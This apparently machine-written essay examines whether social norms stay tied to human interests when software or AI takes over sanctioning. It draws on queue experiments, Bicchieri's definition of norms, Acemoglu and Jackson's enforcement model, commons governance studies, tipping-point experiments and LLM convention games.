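# Social norms sustained by human sanction when AI mediates enforcement

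## What norms and sanctions are, and the claim about human participation

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think they should too. Norms cover how people greet strangers, share food, dress for a funeral and wait their turn. No legislature writes them, and usually no official enforces them. They last partly because people watch one another and respond to breaches with a frown, a complaint, gossip or exclusion. These are examples of sanctions, which are responses that discourage breaking a norm or reward following it.

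Software now does some of the work of enforcing norms. It removes posts from social media, turns customers' opinions of a driver into a score, flags slow workers, and answers people who ask a chatbot whether they behaved badly. Whether norms will keep reflecting the interests of the people living under them depends on how much that relied on humans doing the watching and punishing.

### Pushing into a queue

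Queues are a convenient case because the strangers in them keep order themselves. Scholars mostly explain informal order by close-knit groups, whose members can punish each other later. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) examines why queues are also reliably orderly, even though the people in them will probably never meet again and no law enforces the order.

In the 1980s the psychologist Stanley Milgram and colleagues tested how people defend that order. PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* describes the protocol. Assistants visited 129 queues in New York, at betting shops, railway stations and elsewhere. They stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here", and faced forward. They left when someone told them off, or after a minute. In about half of the queues nobody reacted. *If others jump to the queue front, how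 long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) breaks down the reactions. Someone took physical action in 10% of queues (from a tap on the shoulder to a shove), someone objected aloud in 21%, and someone glared or gestured in 15%.

Where people stood in the queue strongly affected whether they objected. When one of Milgram's assistants pushed in, the person directly behind objected 36% of the time, the next person back 14%, and people further back never, though all of them lost the same amount of time. Jarrett (2008) also remarks on this oddity in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*. The person directly in front of the intruder, who lost no time, objected 23% of the time. Two intruders at once drew objections in 91% of queues. In another version, Milgram planted two more assistants just behind where the intruder stepped in, and objections fell to 5%.

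White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, cite this experiment as evidence that people rebuff most unjustified attempts to cut in. That overstates the result for lone intruders, who were rebuffed only about half the time. Milgram thought people put up with some queue-jumping because a quarrel could make the challenger lose their place in line and delay everybody. Any fair comparison with software therefore has to recognize that the human enforcement it replaces is inconsistent and depends a good deal on who happens to be standing where.

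### Bicchieri's definition

Fear of such unreliable sanctions can hardly be the only reason people wait. In an influential account, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) argues that people follow a norm on condition that enough others follow it and expect them to follow it too (*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*).

Her formal version runs as follows. Take a rule *R* (join at the back), a type of situation *S* (people waiting at a counter) and a population *P*. The rule is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* consists of people who meet two conditions:

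1. They know that *R* exists and applies in *S*.
2. They prefer to conform to *R* in *S*, provided that (a) they believe enough of *P* conforms, and (b) they believe enough of *P* expects them to conform.

Bicchieri calls the belief in (a) an empirical expectation and the belief in (b) a normative expectation. Some people will conform only if they also believe that the others want them to conform and may sanction them. How many others count as "enough" varies from person to person.

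The definition applies to situations in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. Bicchieri's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows the money at stake for one player and two ways of ranking the outcomes.

| Player's choice / other's choice | Player's payoff | Rank for a narrowly self-interested player | Rank for a norm follower |
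|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 4th | 4th |
| Defect / cooperate | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Defect / defect | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |

A self-interested player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. A norm follower wants to match the other player, cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. Two norm followers can therefore reach a stable outcome of either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what each expects of the other. The same people might all wait quietly or all push, and order can collapse when their beliefs about each other change, even if their underlying preferences stay the same.

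This is why Bicchieri distinguishes between whether a norm exists and whether people follow it. A norm exists if enough people would conform given the right expectations, even if they currently don't. For example, she cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would then have to repay. Their efforts to avoid owing favours were the only sign that they had a norm of returning them.

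Sanctions help sustain norms, but their role is limited. Some norms have no enforcers, and many people comply simply because they accept that others are entitled to expect it. Taking over the sanctioning therefore does not by itself give a company control of the norm.

Laws differ from norms because legislators write them down and officials back them with formal penalties. Habits differ from norms because they don't depend on expectations about anyone else. Bicchieri, for example, brushes her teeth whether or not other people do. Platform rules, a company's written terms for using its service, look more like laws than norms because the company writes them and its staff or software applies them. A platform rule may or may not match what users already expect of each other. Someone who avoids a word only because a filter deletes it is obeying a platform rule, and on Bicchieri's definition no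 social norm against the word exists until users hold each other to it.

### Who does the sanctioning

In Milgram's queues, the person behind the intruder lost time, so an objection from that person is second-party punishment, which is retaliation by the victim. The person in front lost nothing, and an objection from someone unharmed is third-party punishment. Both are peer sanctions because ordinary members of the group impose them. A shop assistant who sends the intruder to the back imposes an official sanction, because the job gives the assistant authority to do so.

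People mind breaches even when they lose nothing by them. In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) gave queue-jumping scenarios to fans waiting overnight for places near the stage. Jarrett reports that the fans were equally upset whether the intruder came in ahead of them or behind. Being upset is easier than speaking up, as the New York figures show. There is also some evidence that official sanctions displace peer ones. PsyPost's *Holiday shopping madness* describes a study in which shoppers were less likely to punish someone for making a mess if a store employee had already punished that person. If a machine's penalty has the same effect, automation would reduce peer sanctions without anyone intending it.

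A second definition is based on these reactions and leaves out beliefs. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as a way to look for norms in other species, which can't be asked about their expectations. It calls a pattern of behaviour socially maintained when individuals keep to it because of how the community reacts to conformity and violations. Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape have no norm of drinking there, because thirst and geography explain the pattern. The community's reactions can be negative (attack, gossip, withheld cooperation) or positive (praise, inclusion, status), and they don't have to be deliberate. If odd behaviour merely startles others into keeping their distance, that distance still acts as a penalty.

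*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) restates this to cover groups that mix people and AI. The members must be able to affect one another, each must act as if it has something at stake, and each must have some means of affecting what the others have at stake. The paper's test is to remove those means and see whether the pattern disappears. If it survives, either the environment was producing it or the members have internalised a norm that sanctions once upheld.

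They also require that a norm could have turned out differently. Their example is sharecropping, in which landowner and labourer split the harvest. Survey data from over 300 Indian villages showed nearly everyone within a village using the same terms, while the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. If circumstances don't determine which norm a community ends up with, it matters whose reactions do, and under this definition some of those reactions can come from machines.

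### Five steps of enforcement

"Enforcement" is a single word for several jobs. In a queue they look like this:

1. Setting a rule. Custom supplies "first come, first served".
2. Detecting a breach. Somebody sees the intruder step in.
3. Judging it. Perhaps the newcomer is rejoining a friend, or has a train to catch.
4. Imposing a sanction, which may be a cough, a complaint or a shove.
5. Revising the rule. People start letting parents with small children go first, and after a while the exception belongs to the rule.

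The same few people do all five jobs, some within seconds. Software can take over any one of these jobs and leave the rest to people, so knowing that a system is "automated" is of little use without knowing which jobs it does.

The third step is harder than it looks. White and colleagues showed American adults cartoons of children lining up for a snack and asked when going to the front was acceptable. One girl, for instance, already has her snack and only wants a napkin. Their hypothesis was that people approve of the exceptions that everyone in the line would agree to, and they borrowed a condition from queueing theory for when such an agreement can hold among self-interested people who queue repeatedly:

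δ / (1 − δ) ≥ [c_L / (c_H − c_L)] × [1 / (α(1 − α))]

δ measures how much people value future occasions, c_H and c_L measure how bad waiting is for someone in a hurry and someone who isn't, and α is the share of people in a hurry. The bargain behind the condition is "I let you in today, and somebody lets me in when I am late." Suppose waiting is five times as bad for someone in a hurry. If half the people in queues are in a hurry, the bargain holds once δ reaches 0.5. If only a tenth are, δ has to reach about 0.74, because most people will seldom need the favour back. White and colleagues combined this condition with a simpler consideration, whether the child would get a snack without having waited for it. The resulting model correlated above 0.9 with average judgements, but they tested it on the same data they had used to fit it. A detector that records only who stepped out of order would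 treat the girl with the napkin and a greedy child alike.

### The argument from human participation

The claim that human enforcers keep norms tied to human interests is a special case of a broader argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. People steer these systems explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because nothing gets done without their labour and thought. A state funded by taxes has more reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content than one funded by oil revenue, and the paper gives oil-funded states as a real example of this dependence weakening.

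They expect both kinds of influence to shrink as AI takes over the work. The systems could then drift away from what people want even if every individual AI did what its operator asked. They call this step-by-step loss of influence gradual disempowerment. It is a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because, as they point out, nobody has yet seen a society that did not depend on people.

Kulveit and colleagues treat cultural practices and ideas as variants that need human hosts, so a practice that ruins its hosts tends to vanish with them. They list content moderation, alongside education and critical discourse, among the ways people deliberately guide culture, but they give no separate account of norm enforcement. Their discussion of states comes closer. They point to officials who use discretion in applying the law, soldiers and police who can refuse orders, and the threat of protest, which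 forces governments to respond. They argue that this kind of human involvement keeps institutions "at least somewhat tethered to human needs and values".

Applying the argument to queues, platforms and workplaces could therefore fail even if the original argument holds. People also enforce norms that harm them, so participation alone guarantees little. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that AI systems may reinforce existing norms, discourage some behaviour through monitoring and moderation, or introduce new expectations. They leave it as an empirical question whether any of these effects become lasting norms.

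The application predicts a difference in responsiveness, which is how far a norm weakens or changes when the people living under it stop wanting it. A responsive norm is not necessarily a good one, since a rule protecting an unpopular minority may be better if it is unresponsive. The claim that human enforcement makes norms responsive has three parts, and each could be false on its own.

A rule that relies on volunteers to punish breaches should weaken when they stop bothering, much as an order loses force when soldiers won't carry it out. In half of Milgram's queues, people did nothing about a breach even though they presumably liked the rule. Software does not get bored or embarrassed, and its operator can keep enforcing a rule long after users have lost interest in it. This part of the claim is wrong if people keep punishing breaches of rules they no longer want. It matters less if the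 companies running the software relax enforcement whenever users' views shift.

People who break rules can also force them to change. Open disobedience makes enforcement harder and shows onlookers how many others object. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private conduct may decay very quickly once people learn how common violations are. A system that removes breaches before anyone sees them would keep that information from spreading. This would matter less if disobedience seldom changed rules when neighbours enforced them.

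The last part is that people send each other messages by punishing, an idea that owes more to Bicchieri than to Kulveit and colleagues. Someone who tells a person cutting in line to go to the back also lets everyone in earshot know that at least one person present thinks people ought to wait. Remarks like that strengthen the normative expectations that conditional followers rely on. A user whose post is deleted learns that a company's system rejected it, but possibly nobody learns anything about what the other users think. If users take the deletion as speaking for the community, however, much of the message would still get through.

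## How people's willingness to enforce limits which rules survive

Louis XIII outlawed duelling in France in 1626. He and Louis XIV even executed officers who took part, yet officers kept duelling. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, the economists Acemoglu and Jackson (2014) attribute this largely to a shortage of people willing to report duels. The authorities rarely saw duels themselves, so they had to rely on reports from participants and bystanders, but the upper classes and soldiers regarded duelling as normal. Officials and juries can also soften a law, but a duel that nobody reports never reaches them. In Britain, several leading politicians and prime ministers fought duels despite a ban.

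The story illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, and its numbers are doubtful. Acemoglu and Jackson cite 10,000 duels and over 4,000 deaths among French officers in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. National Geographic's *En garde! Why France was the dueling capital of Europe* (2016) gives nearly the same figures for the reign of Henry IV, which ended 16 years before the ban. Someone may have attached one estimate to two reigns, so the figures can't show how much difference the ban made.

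Still, the explanation clearly illustrates the first part of the claim about human enforcement, that a rule weakens when volunteers no longer bother to enforce it.

### The model

Acemoglu and Jackson turned the explanation into a mathematical model, which they published in a journal in 2017 under the same title. One of their examples is tax evasion between business partners.

1. Each person has a type θ between 0 and 1, which is how much tax they would evade if they had only themselves to please.
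2. Each person chooses how much to evade, *b*, before knowing who their partner will be. Chance then pairs people up.
3. The government sets a legal limit *L*. Anything above *L* is a breach.
4. Officials observe what a pair is doing with probability η (eta).
5. If officials miss a breach, the partner can report it. Only a partner who obeys the law can do so, because an investigation would expose a law-breaking partner too.
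6. A violator whom officials or a partner expose pays a fine φ and has to cut back to *L*.

Everyone tries to make the following payoff as large as possible:

u = −a(B − θ)² − (1 − a)(B − B_partner)² − ζ_m B_partner − ζ_o ΣB_others − [η + (1 − η)w]φ

*B* is a person's behavior after any enforcement. The first term is the discomfort of departing from one's own preference, and the second is the loss from behaving differently from one's partner. For example, two firms find it hard to hide a sale if one declares half of it and the other three quarters. The number *a* sets the balance between these two terms, and a low *a* means people care a lot about matching their partner. The two ζ terms are the harm from other people's evasion. The last term is the expected fine, which applies only to people who break the law, and *w* is 1 if the partner reports them and 0 otherwise.

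In the basic version, a law-abiding person always gains by reporting, because reporting reduces both the harm and the mismatch. If a share *c* of potential partners obeys the law, a violator's risk of exposure is therefore η + (1 − η)c.

Unless the fine is very high, the same law can lead to quite different outcomes. Everyone may obey it, in which case a lone violator would certainly be exposed, or so many people may break it that few are able to report violations and breaking it is fairly safe. As in Bicchieri's account of norms, the outcome depends largely on what people expect of each other.

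### What near-complete detection changes

The numbers below are an illustration and don't come from the paper.

| Chance of official or automatic detection (η) | Risk if 90% of partners obey and report | Risk if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 99.5% | 96.5% |

Suppose someone stands to gain 50 from a breach that carries a fine of 100. When officials detect a tenth of breaches, this person obeys only while most others cooperate with enforcement. When software detects 95%, the person obeys whether or not they do. Near-complete automatic detection therefore removes the public's ability to weaken a rule by refusing to help enforce it.

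This limit gets stronger as people react to one another. Suppose a rule has become unpopular, and people's gains from breaking it are now spread evenly from 0 to 100, while the fine is 80. At first 90% of people still obey. With η at 0.1, the expected fine is about 73, so only 73% keep obeying. That lowers the expected fine for everyone, so compliance drops to 60% and eventually settles at about 29%. With η at 0.95, it settles at about 79%, and an outsider could easily mistake that level of compliance for public support.

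Governments can override the public with large fines as well as with detection. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that a large enough fine produces full compliance even if officials never detect anything, because a few people always prefer to stay under the limit and will report those who exceed it. Governments can also pay informants. The US tax agency offers them up to 30% of the money it recovers, and it paid one former banker more than $100 million.

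Executions didn't stop the duellists, however, and another version of the model may explain why. People who break a law often seek each other out, as smugglers and duellists do. If half of all pairings match people of the same type and the rest are random, a violator in a population that is 90% law-abiding meets a law-abiding partner only 45% of the time. With η at 0.1, the violator's risk of being caught drops from 91% to about 50%. Software that monitors everyone would catch violators just as easily when their partners were also breaking the law.

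Reporting also takes effort. When Acemoglu and Jackson make reporting slightly burdensome in their model, people let breaches just above the limit go, so the enforced limit is looser than the written one. In Milgram's queues, people could also lose their place by challenging an intruder. These burdens don't keep a program from acting on small breaches, so a company that automates a rule without rewriting it may make it stricter in practice.

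### Sudden and gradual changes

Acemoglu and Jackson also model successive generations. Each person settles on a behaviour when young, then deals with one member of the older generation and later with one of the next. An older person who obeyed the law in force when they were young may still report lawbreaking.

If the government suddenly imposes a much stricter limit, the older generation won't help enforce it. An older trader who reports a young partner would force that partner down to the new limit, and would then have to put up with the mismatch between the partner's behavior and their own habits. The young foresee this, and all of them break the law. Some people with very low types obey later, but the society never reaches full compliance. If the government tightens the limit in small steps, it can reach the same limit with everyone obeying throughout.

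In a simplified case, the older generation's behaviour is 0.5, the fine is 0.05, and people care almost only about matching their partners. Obeying the law then lowers a person's payoff by the square of the gap between the limit and 0.5. Breaking it lowers the payoff by η times the sum of that square and the fine, because a violator whom officials catch must pay the fine and also cut back to the limit.

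- The limit drops straight to 0.2 and η is 0.1. Obeying costs 0.09 and breaking costs 0.014, so people break the law.
- The limit drops to 0.45 and η is 0.1. Obeying costs 0.0025 and breaking about 0.005, so people obey. Behaviour settles at 0.45, and five more steps like this bring it to 0.2.
- The limit drops straight to 0.2 and η is 0.95. Obeying costs 0.09 and breaking 0.133, so people obey at once.

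Acemoglu and Jackson prove the contrast between sudden and gradual laws only for cases in which official detection is rare enough and people care enough about matching each other's behavior. That fits the worry about automation, since better detection lets a rule-maker change the law suddenly instead of gradually. But human enforcement also has a weakness, because people's reluctance to report protects them only from sudden changes. A patient authority can still lead them in small steps to a rule they would have resisted if it had come all at once.

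### The brake also protects bad conduct

The model concerns laws that a government sets from outside, and in it "norm" means the behaviour people expect from others. Bicchieri's definition also requires beliefs about what others ought to do. People in the model report a partner who breaks the law because the breach harms them, not because they approve of the law, so someone who hates the law but obeys it out of fear will report as readily as anyone. Public dislike therefore weakens enforcement only once it leads people to break the law or stop bothering to report. Enforcement is more complicated outside the model, where people sometimes enforce norms against their own interest.

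A bigger problem for the claim is that people's reluctance to enforce rules weakens good rules as well as bad ones. Acemoglu and Jackson cite estimates that Greeks evaded 30% of taxes in 2011, compared with 7% in the United Kingdom, and they attribute the difference partly to social norms. Where most businesses cheat, few can risk inviting an inspector in, and the same is true of a police officer whose colleagues all take bribes. Insiders' reports are very important for exposing such offences. In data from 2014, tips first exposed 42.2% of occupational frauds, while law enforcement agencies detected only 2.2% on their own.

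Racial discrimination was the norm in the American South in the 1950s, and Acemoglu and Jackson credit the enforcement of federal civil rights law with changing it. The law would have had little chance if it had needed the support of most white Southerners.

How much a breach harms others largely determines whether people's willingness to enforce rules should keep limiting which ones survive. In the model, if the harm is small enough, people are better off overall when some of them break the law than when everyone obeys, because two partners who both want to exceed the legal limit can do so without harming others much. This argument fails as the harm grows.

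An unpopular law can also weaken the enforcement of other laws. In an extended model with two laws, making one very strict turns many people into offenders, who then can't safely report breaches of the other. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest that harsh laws on minor drug crime may protect gangs and thieves in inner cities this way. Automatic detection would reduce this effect because it doesn't depend on reports from residents with clean records.

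### Ranchers who ignored the law

In *Of Coase and Cattle*, the legal scholar Ellickson (1986) asked whether changing a legal rule matters when neighbours do the enforcing. He interviewed 73 people in Shasta County, northern California, including 28 landowners. In most of the county, the "open range", cattle owners didn't have to pay for damage when their animals strayed onto unfenced land, but in "closed range" areas they did. The county's elected board had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945.

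The legal rules on stray cattle made almost no difference to how neighbours settled disputes. Nearly everyone held that owners are responsible for their animals, wherever the land was, and that a good neighbour puts up with minor damage. Someone who found a stray cow phoned its owner, who fetched it and apologised. Ranchers sometimes fed another person's animal for months and asked for nothing. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's cattle and turned down replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

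People who repeatedly let their animals stray faced escalating penalties. Gossip came first and was usually enough. After that, a victim might drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners told Ellickson they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot cattle, which is a crime in California. One rancher warned a law enforcement official that he meant to castrate a trespassing bull, and the official replied that he "would have deaf ears". In most years, nobody sued over straying livestock in the county's courts. An insurance adjuster with twenty years' experience couldn't recall any rancher claiming for trespass damage.

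Social pressure failed against people who didn't care what their neighbours thought. A rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis had lived in the county for about ten years and let his herds roam. Neither gossip nor complaints to the cattlemen's association stopped him. Residents eventually petitioned the county to close the range around him, and that failed too. Better detection wouldn't have helped, since everybody knew whose cattle they were.

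Ellickson acknowledges that he didn't choose the landowners at random and that they were probably older, richer and more settled than average. Some misremembered events, and he suspected a few of making their own conduct sound better than it was. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, objects that Ellickson's model is flawed and assumes people are rational actors. Even if Ellickson's account is accurate, it supports only half of the claim. It is good evidence that a norm people like can outlast a law that contradicts it, but it can't show that a norm dies when its enforcers lose interest, because nobody in Shasta County had stopped wanting cattle owners to take responsibility.

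### Guards who answer to the users

Many communities have run forests, fisheries and irrigation systems under their own rules, some successfully and others not. In 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom proposed eight "design principles" that seemed to characterise the long-lived arrangements. Several concern enforcement. In these arrangements, most users can help change the rules, monitors are users themselves or answer to them, and penalties start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.

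*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these ideas against 91 later studies. It split the eight principles into eleven and coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. The table uses the cases with enough information on each point.

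| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Monitors are present and active | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Penalties rise by degrees | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |

Of the eleven principles, accountable monitors had the strongest link with success. This matters for any comparison with software, because a camera in a forest would count as an active monitor, but its accountability to the villagers would depend on who owns it and who can have it removed.

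In the Nepali forest of Jylachitti, villagers hired two monitors, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, another forest in Nepal, local authorities paid the guards, and the municipality banned the harvesting of all forest products, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had traditionally collected for animal bedding and firewood. Few people complied, monitoring was poor, and overuse was becoming a problem by the end of the study. The ban looks much like the sudden strict law in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, and the villagers' refusal to cooperate did not help the forest.

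Correlations like these don't establish causation. Cox and colleagues mention a study of 95 forest communities in India in which those with guards had forests in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards only after a forest was in trouble. Some critics doubt that sanctions matter so much. In one district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend time negotiating agreement over water rather than imposing penalties. Other critics warn that powerful locals or outside officials can take over a process that formally lets every user help make the rules.

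Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases more strictly, counting a community as successful only if its resource hadn't deteriorated and its members weren't in conflict. Successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, while unsuccessful ones had 4.3. Every community with ten or eleven succeeded, but no single principle was enough for success. Accountable monitors mattered for irrigation and forests but much less for fisheries, though 13 of the 20 fishery cases had no information on this point. Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, and the team's coding sometimes differed from that of Cox and colleagues.

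Neither review measured responsiveness directly, and a community can keep its forest healthy for a century under a rule that most members would like to drop. Among the complete cases, one combination that Baggio and colleagues linked to success in irrigation and forestry included every principle except the users' ability to change the rules. The evidence for making enforcers accountable to the people they monitor is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting those people change the rules.

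## How breaking a rule can change it

People who have no vote on a rule can still break it. If others see them do it, those who privately disliked the rule learn that they aren't alone, and some may break it too. One or two people can determine whether enough others follow to end the rule.

### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices that become more or less attractive as other people make them. His main example is joining a riot, but he also mentions strikes and walking out of boring lectures. A person's threshold is the number of others they must see join before they join too.

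In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 0 stays at home, there is no riot. Granovetter also considers replacing the person with threshold 1 with a second person with threshold 2, in which case only one person riots. This crowd is almost identical to the first, so he warns against inferring what people want from what a crowd does.

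In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r.

Software can interfere with the way violations change a rule by blocking the first violation or hiding it. Suppose, using invented numbers for Granovetter's threshold model, that 10 of 100 users will break an unpopular rule whatever anyone else does. The other 90 will each break it after seeing a certain number of violators, and these thresholds run from 1 to 90. If everyone sees every violation, the 10 violators become 20, then 30, and eventually 100. With no difference in the users' opinions, the number stops at 19 if a filter hides half of the violations and at 11 if it hides nine in ten.

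Thresholds also depend on danger. Rioters are safer in a large crowd because the police are less likely to arrest any one of them. Near-complete detection removes this protection, as it does for the tax evaders in Acemoglu and Jackson's model.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people make occasional mistakes. Someone whose threshold is ten percentage points above the current level of participation has about a 12% chance of joining anyway at each step. In groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25, only a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly. With a little randomness, participation reached 100% within about 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation faster, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. Blocking one instigator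 in a large group may therefore only delay a cascade, because somebody else will start it by accident, though a filter that hides nearly everything would also hide those accidents.

### Experiments on tipping points

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a determined minority could change what a whole group did. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly matched players saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched, lost money if they didn't, and saw only their partner's answer. Every group soon settled on a name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different one.

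In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the other players were. In one comparison, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere, and people presumably care more about most norms than about which name to give a stranger's face.

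Dissent spread in this game only through direct encounters, so a filter could have weakened it considerably. Suppose confederates make up 30% of a group and software blanks out half of their answers. The new name would appear in about 18% of the answers players could read, which is below the 21% of the largest minority that failed to change the norm. Dissent can also be staged, so a burst of rule-breaking isn't always evidence of what ordinary users want. Centola and colleagues mention commenters whom the Chinese government reportedly encourages to steer online discussion.

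In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied when groups stay stuck with a norm that has become bad for them. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. Players repeatedly met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Players' preferences then switched to green at random times, until everyone would have gained if they had all moved to green together. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was highest for the first people to leave blue.

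The share of people who must leave before the rest have a reason to follow is:

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (b / p)

Here *b* is the extra money from one's preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty for a mismatch. The tipping threshold is 43% if *b* is 14% of *p*, and 30% if *b* is 40% of *p*. People are willing to defect earlier if they believe that doing so will speed up change. Simulations suggested that groups would nearly always change when the threshold was below 35%, and that change would quickly become less likely above that level.

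| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller group | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
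| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' VoxEU summary of the version they published in 2021, reports ten changes out of 12 when the poll and the preference information were combined, one more than the working paper reports.

The baseline groups seem to have got stuck because players had no reason to expect others to act. They hadn't misjudged each other's wishes, since everyone knew how fast preferences were shifting. A poll gave players a reason to expect action, but instant information about behaviour generally didn't. That information even reduced attempts to start a change, apparently because would-be instigators quickly saw that most people were still choosing blue. Making behaviour visible therefore helps a challenge only if people see enough others joining it.

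The fourth row counts against the claim that human sanctions keep norms responsive. When players controlled the penalty, they set it too high and raised it over time. According to VoxEU, people who still preferred blue started this, but people who wanted green later joined in to avoid a messy transition. These players would have done better if a company's software had imposed a small, fixed penalty instead.

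Most of those who went first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* describes how people who always oppose the majority can help a population abandon a choice that no longer suits it, and return to it if circumstances change again. A platform that bans repeat offenders may remove many of these people along with the vandals.

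### Conventions among language models

Some of the participants who tip a group into a new norm may now be software. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had large language models (the systems behind chatbots) play a naming game with each other. Each group usually contained 24 copies of one model. In each round, two copies each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group.

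In three of the four models, groups agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds. Some letters won more often than others even when single agents showed no initial preference. The share of dissenters needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. In groups of one Llama model, agents abandoned the weaker convention without any dissenters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that 3% could move a group of DeepSeek agents from one word to another, while moving it back took more than 63%. No agent had any reason to want either word, so these reversals reflect quirks of the models, not discontent with a rule.

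Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have read about such games. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that agents following this advice would stick to an established convention, so small minorities shouldn't be able to overturn it. That is a good answer for the cases where minorities did overturn a convention, but it doesn't make the game a model of social norms, because the agents never sanctioned each other and, as Anagnou and Salge note of such simulations generally, the results follow largely from payoffs that the experimenters chose.

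Groups that mix people and AI agents are closer to what happens online. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds with changing partners. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups. When agents made up a third, the descriptions were 23% less alike. At three quarters, agreement recovered, but people had moved towards the agents' way of talking, using words like "triangle" where human-led groups preferred "rabbit". People at first resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, then gave way as those expressions became common. Enough agents repeating the same thing could therefore make a rule look more popular, or more widely broken, than it is among humans.

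### Should people be able to break the law?

Legal scholars have argued for years about "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities catch every violation or technology prevents it. Zittrain's *Perfect Enforcement on Tomorrow's Internet* and Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* both appeared in 2008. Mulligan's examples include cameras that photograph cars running red lights and software that searches the web for illegal copies of songs. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* warns that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches in the United States, may offer little protection against such enforcement. Officials could learn that a bedroom drawer contains contraband without opening it.

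People who defend allowing some disobedience argue that courts often get to reconsider a law only because somebody broke it and was charged. Voters also find it hard to judge a ban on something that nobody they know has done. Legislators write broad rules expecting police and prosecutors to use judgment, and a driver may have a good reason to run a red light, such as letting an ambulance through. *Perfect lawmaking and perfect legal compliance* places the hope of using AI to eliminate deviant behaviour in a long history of controlling people through technology, and examines what it could mean for constitutional democracy.

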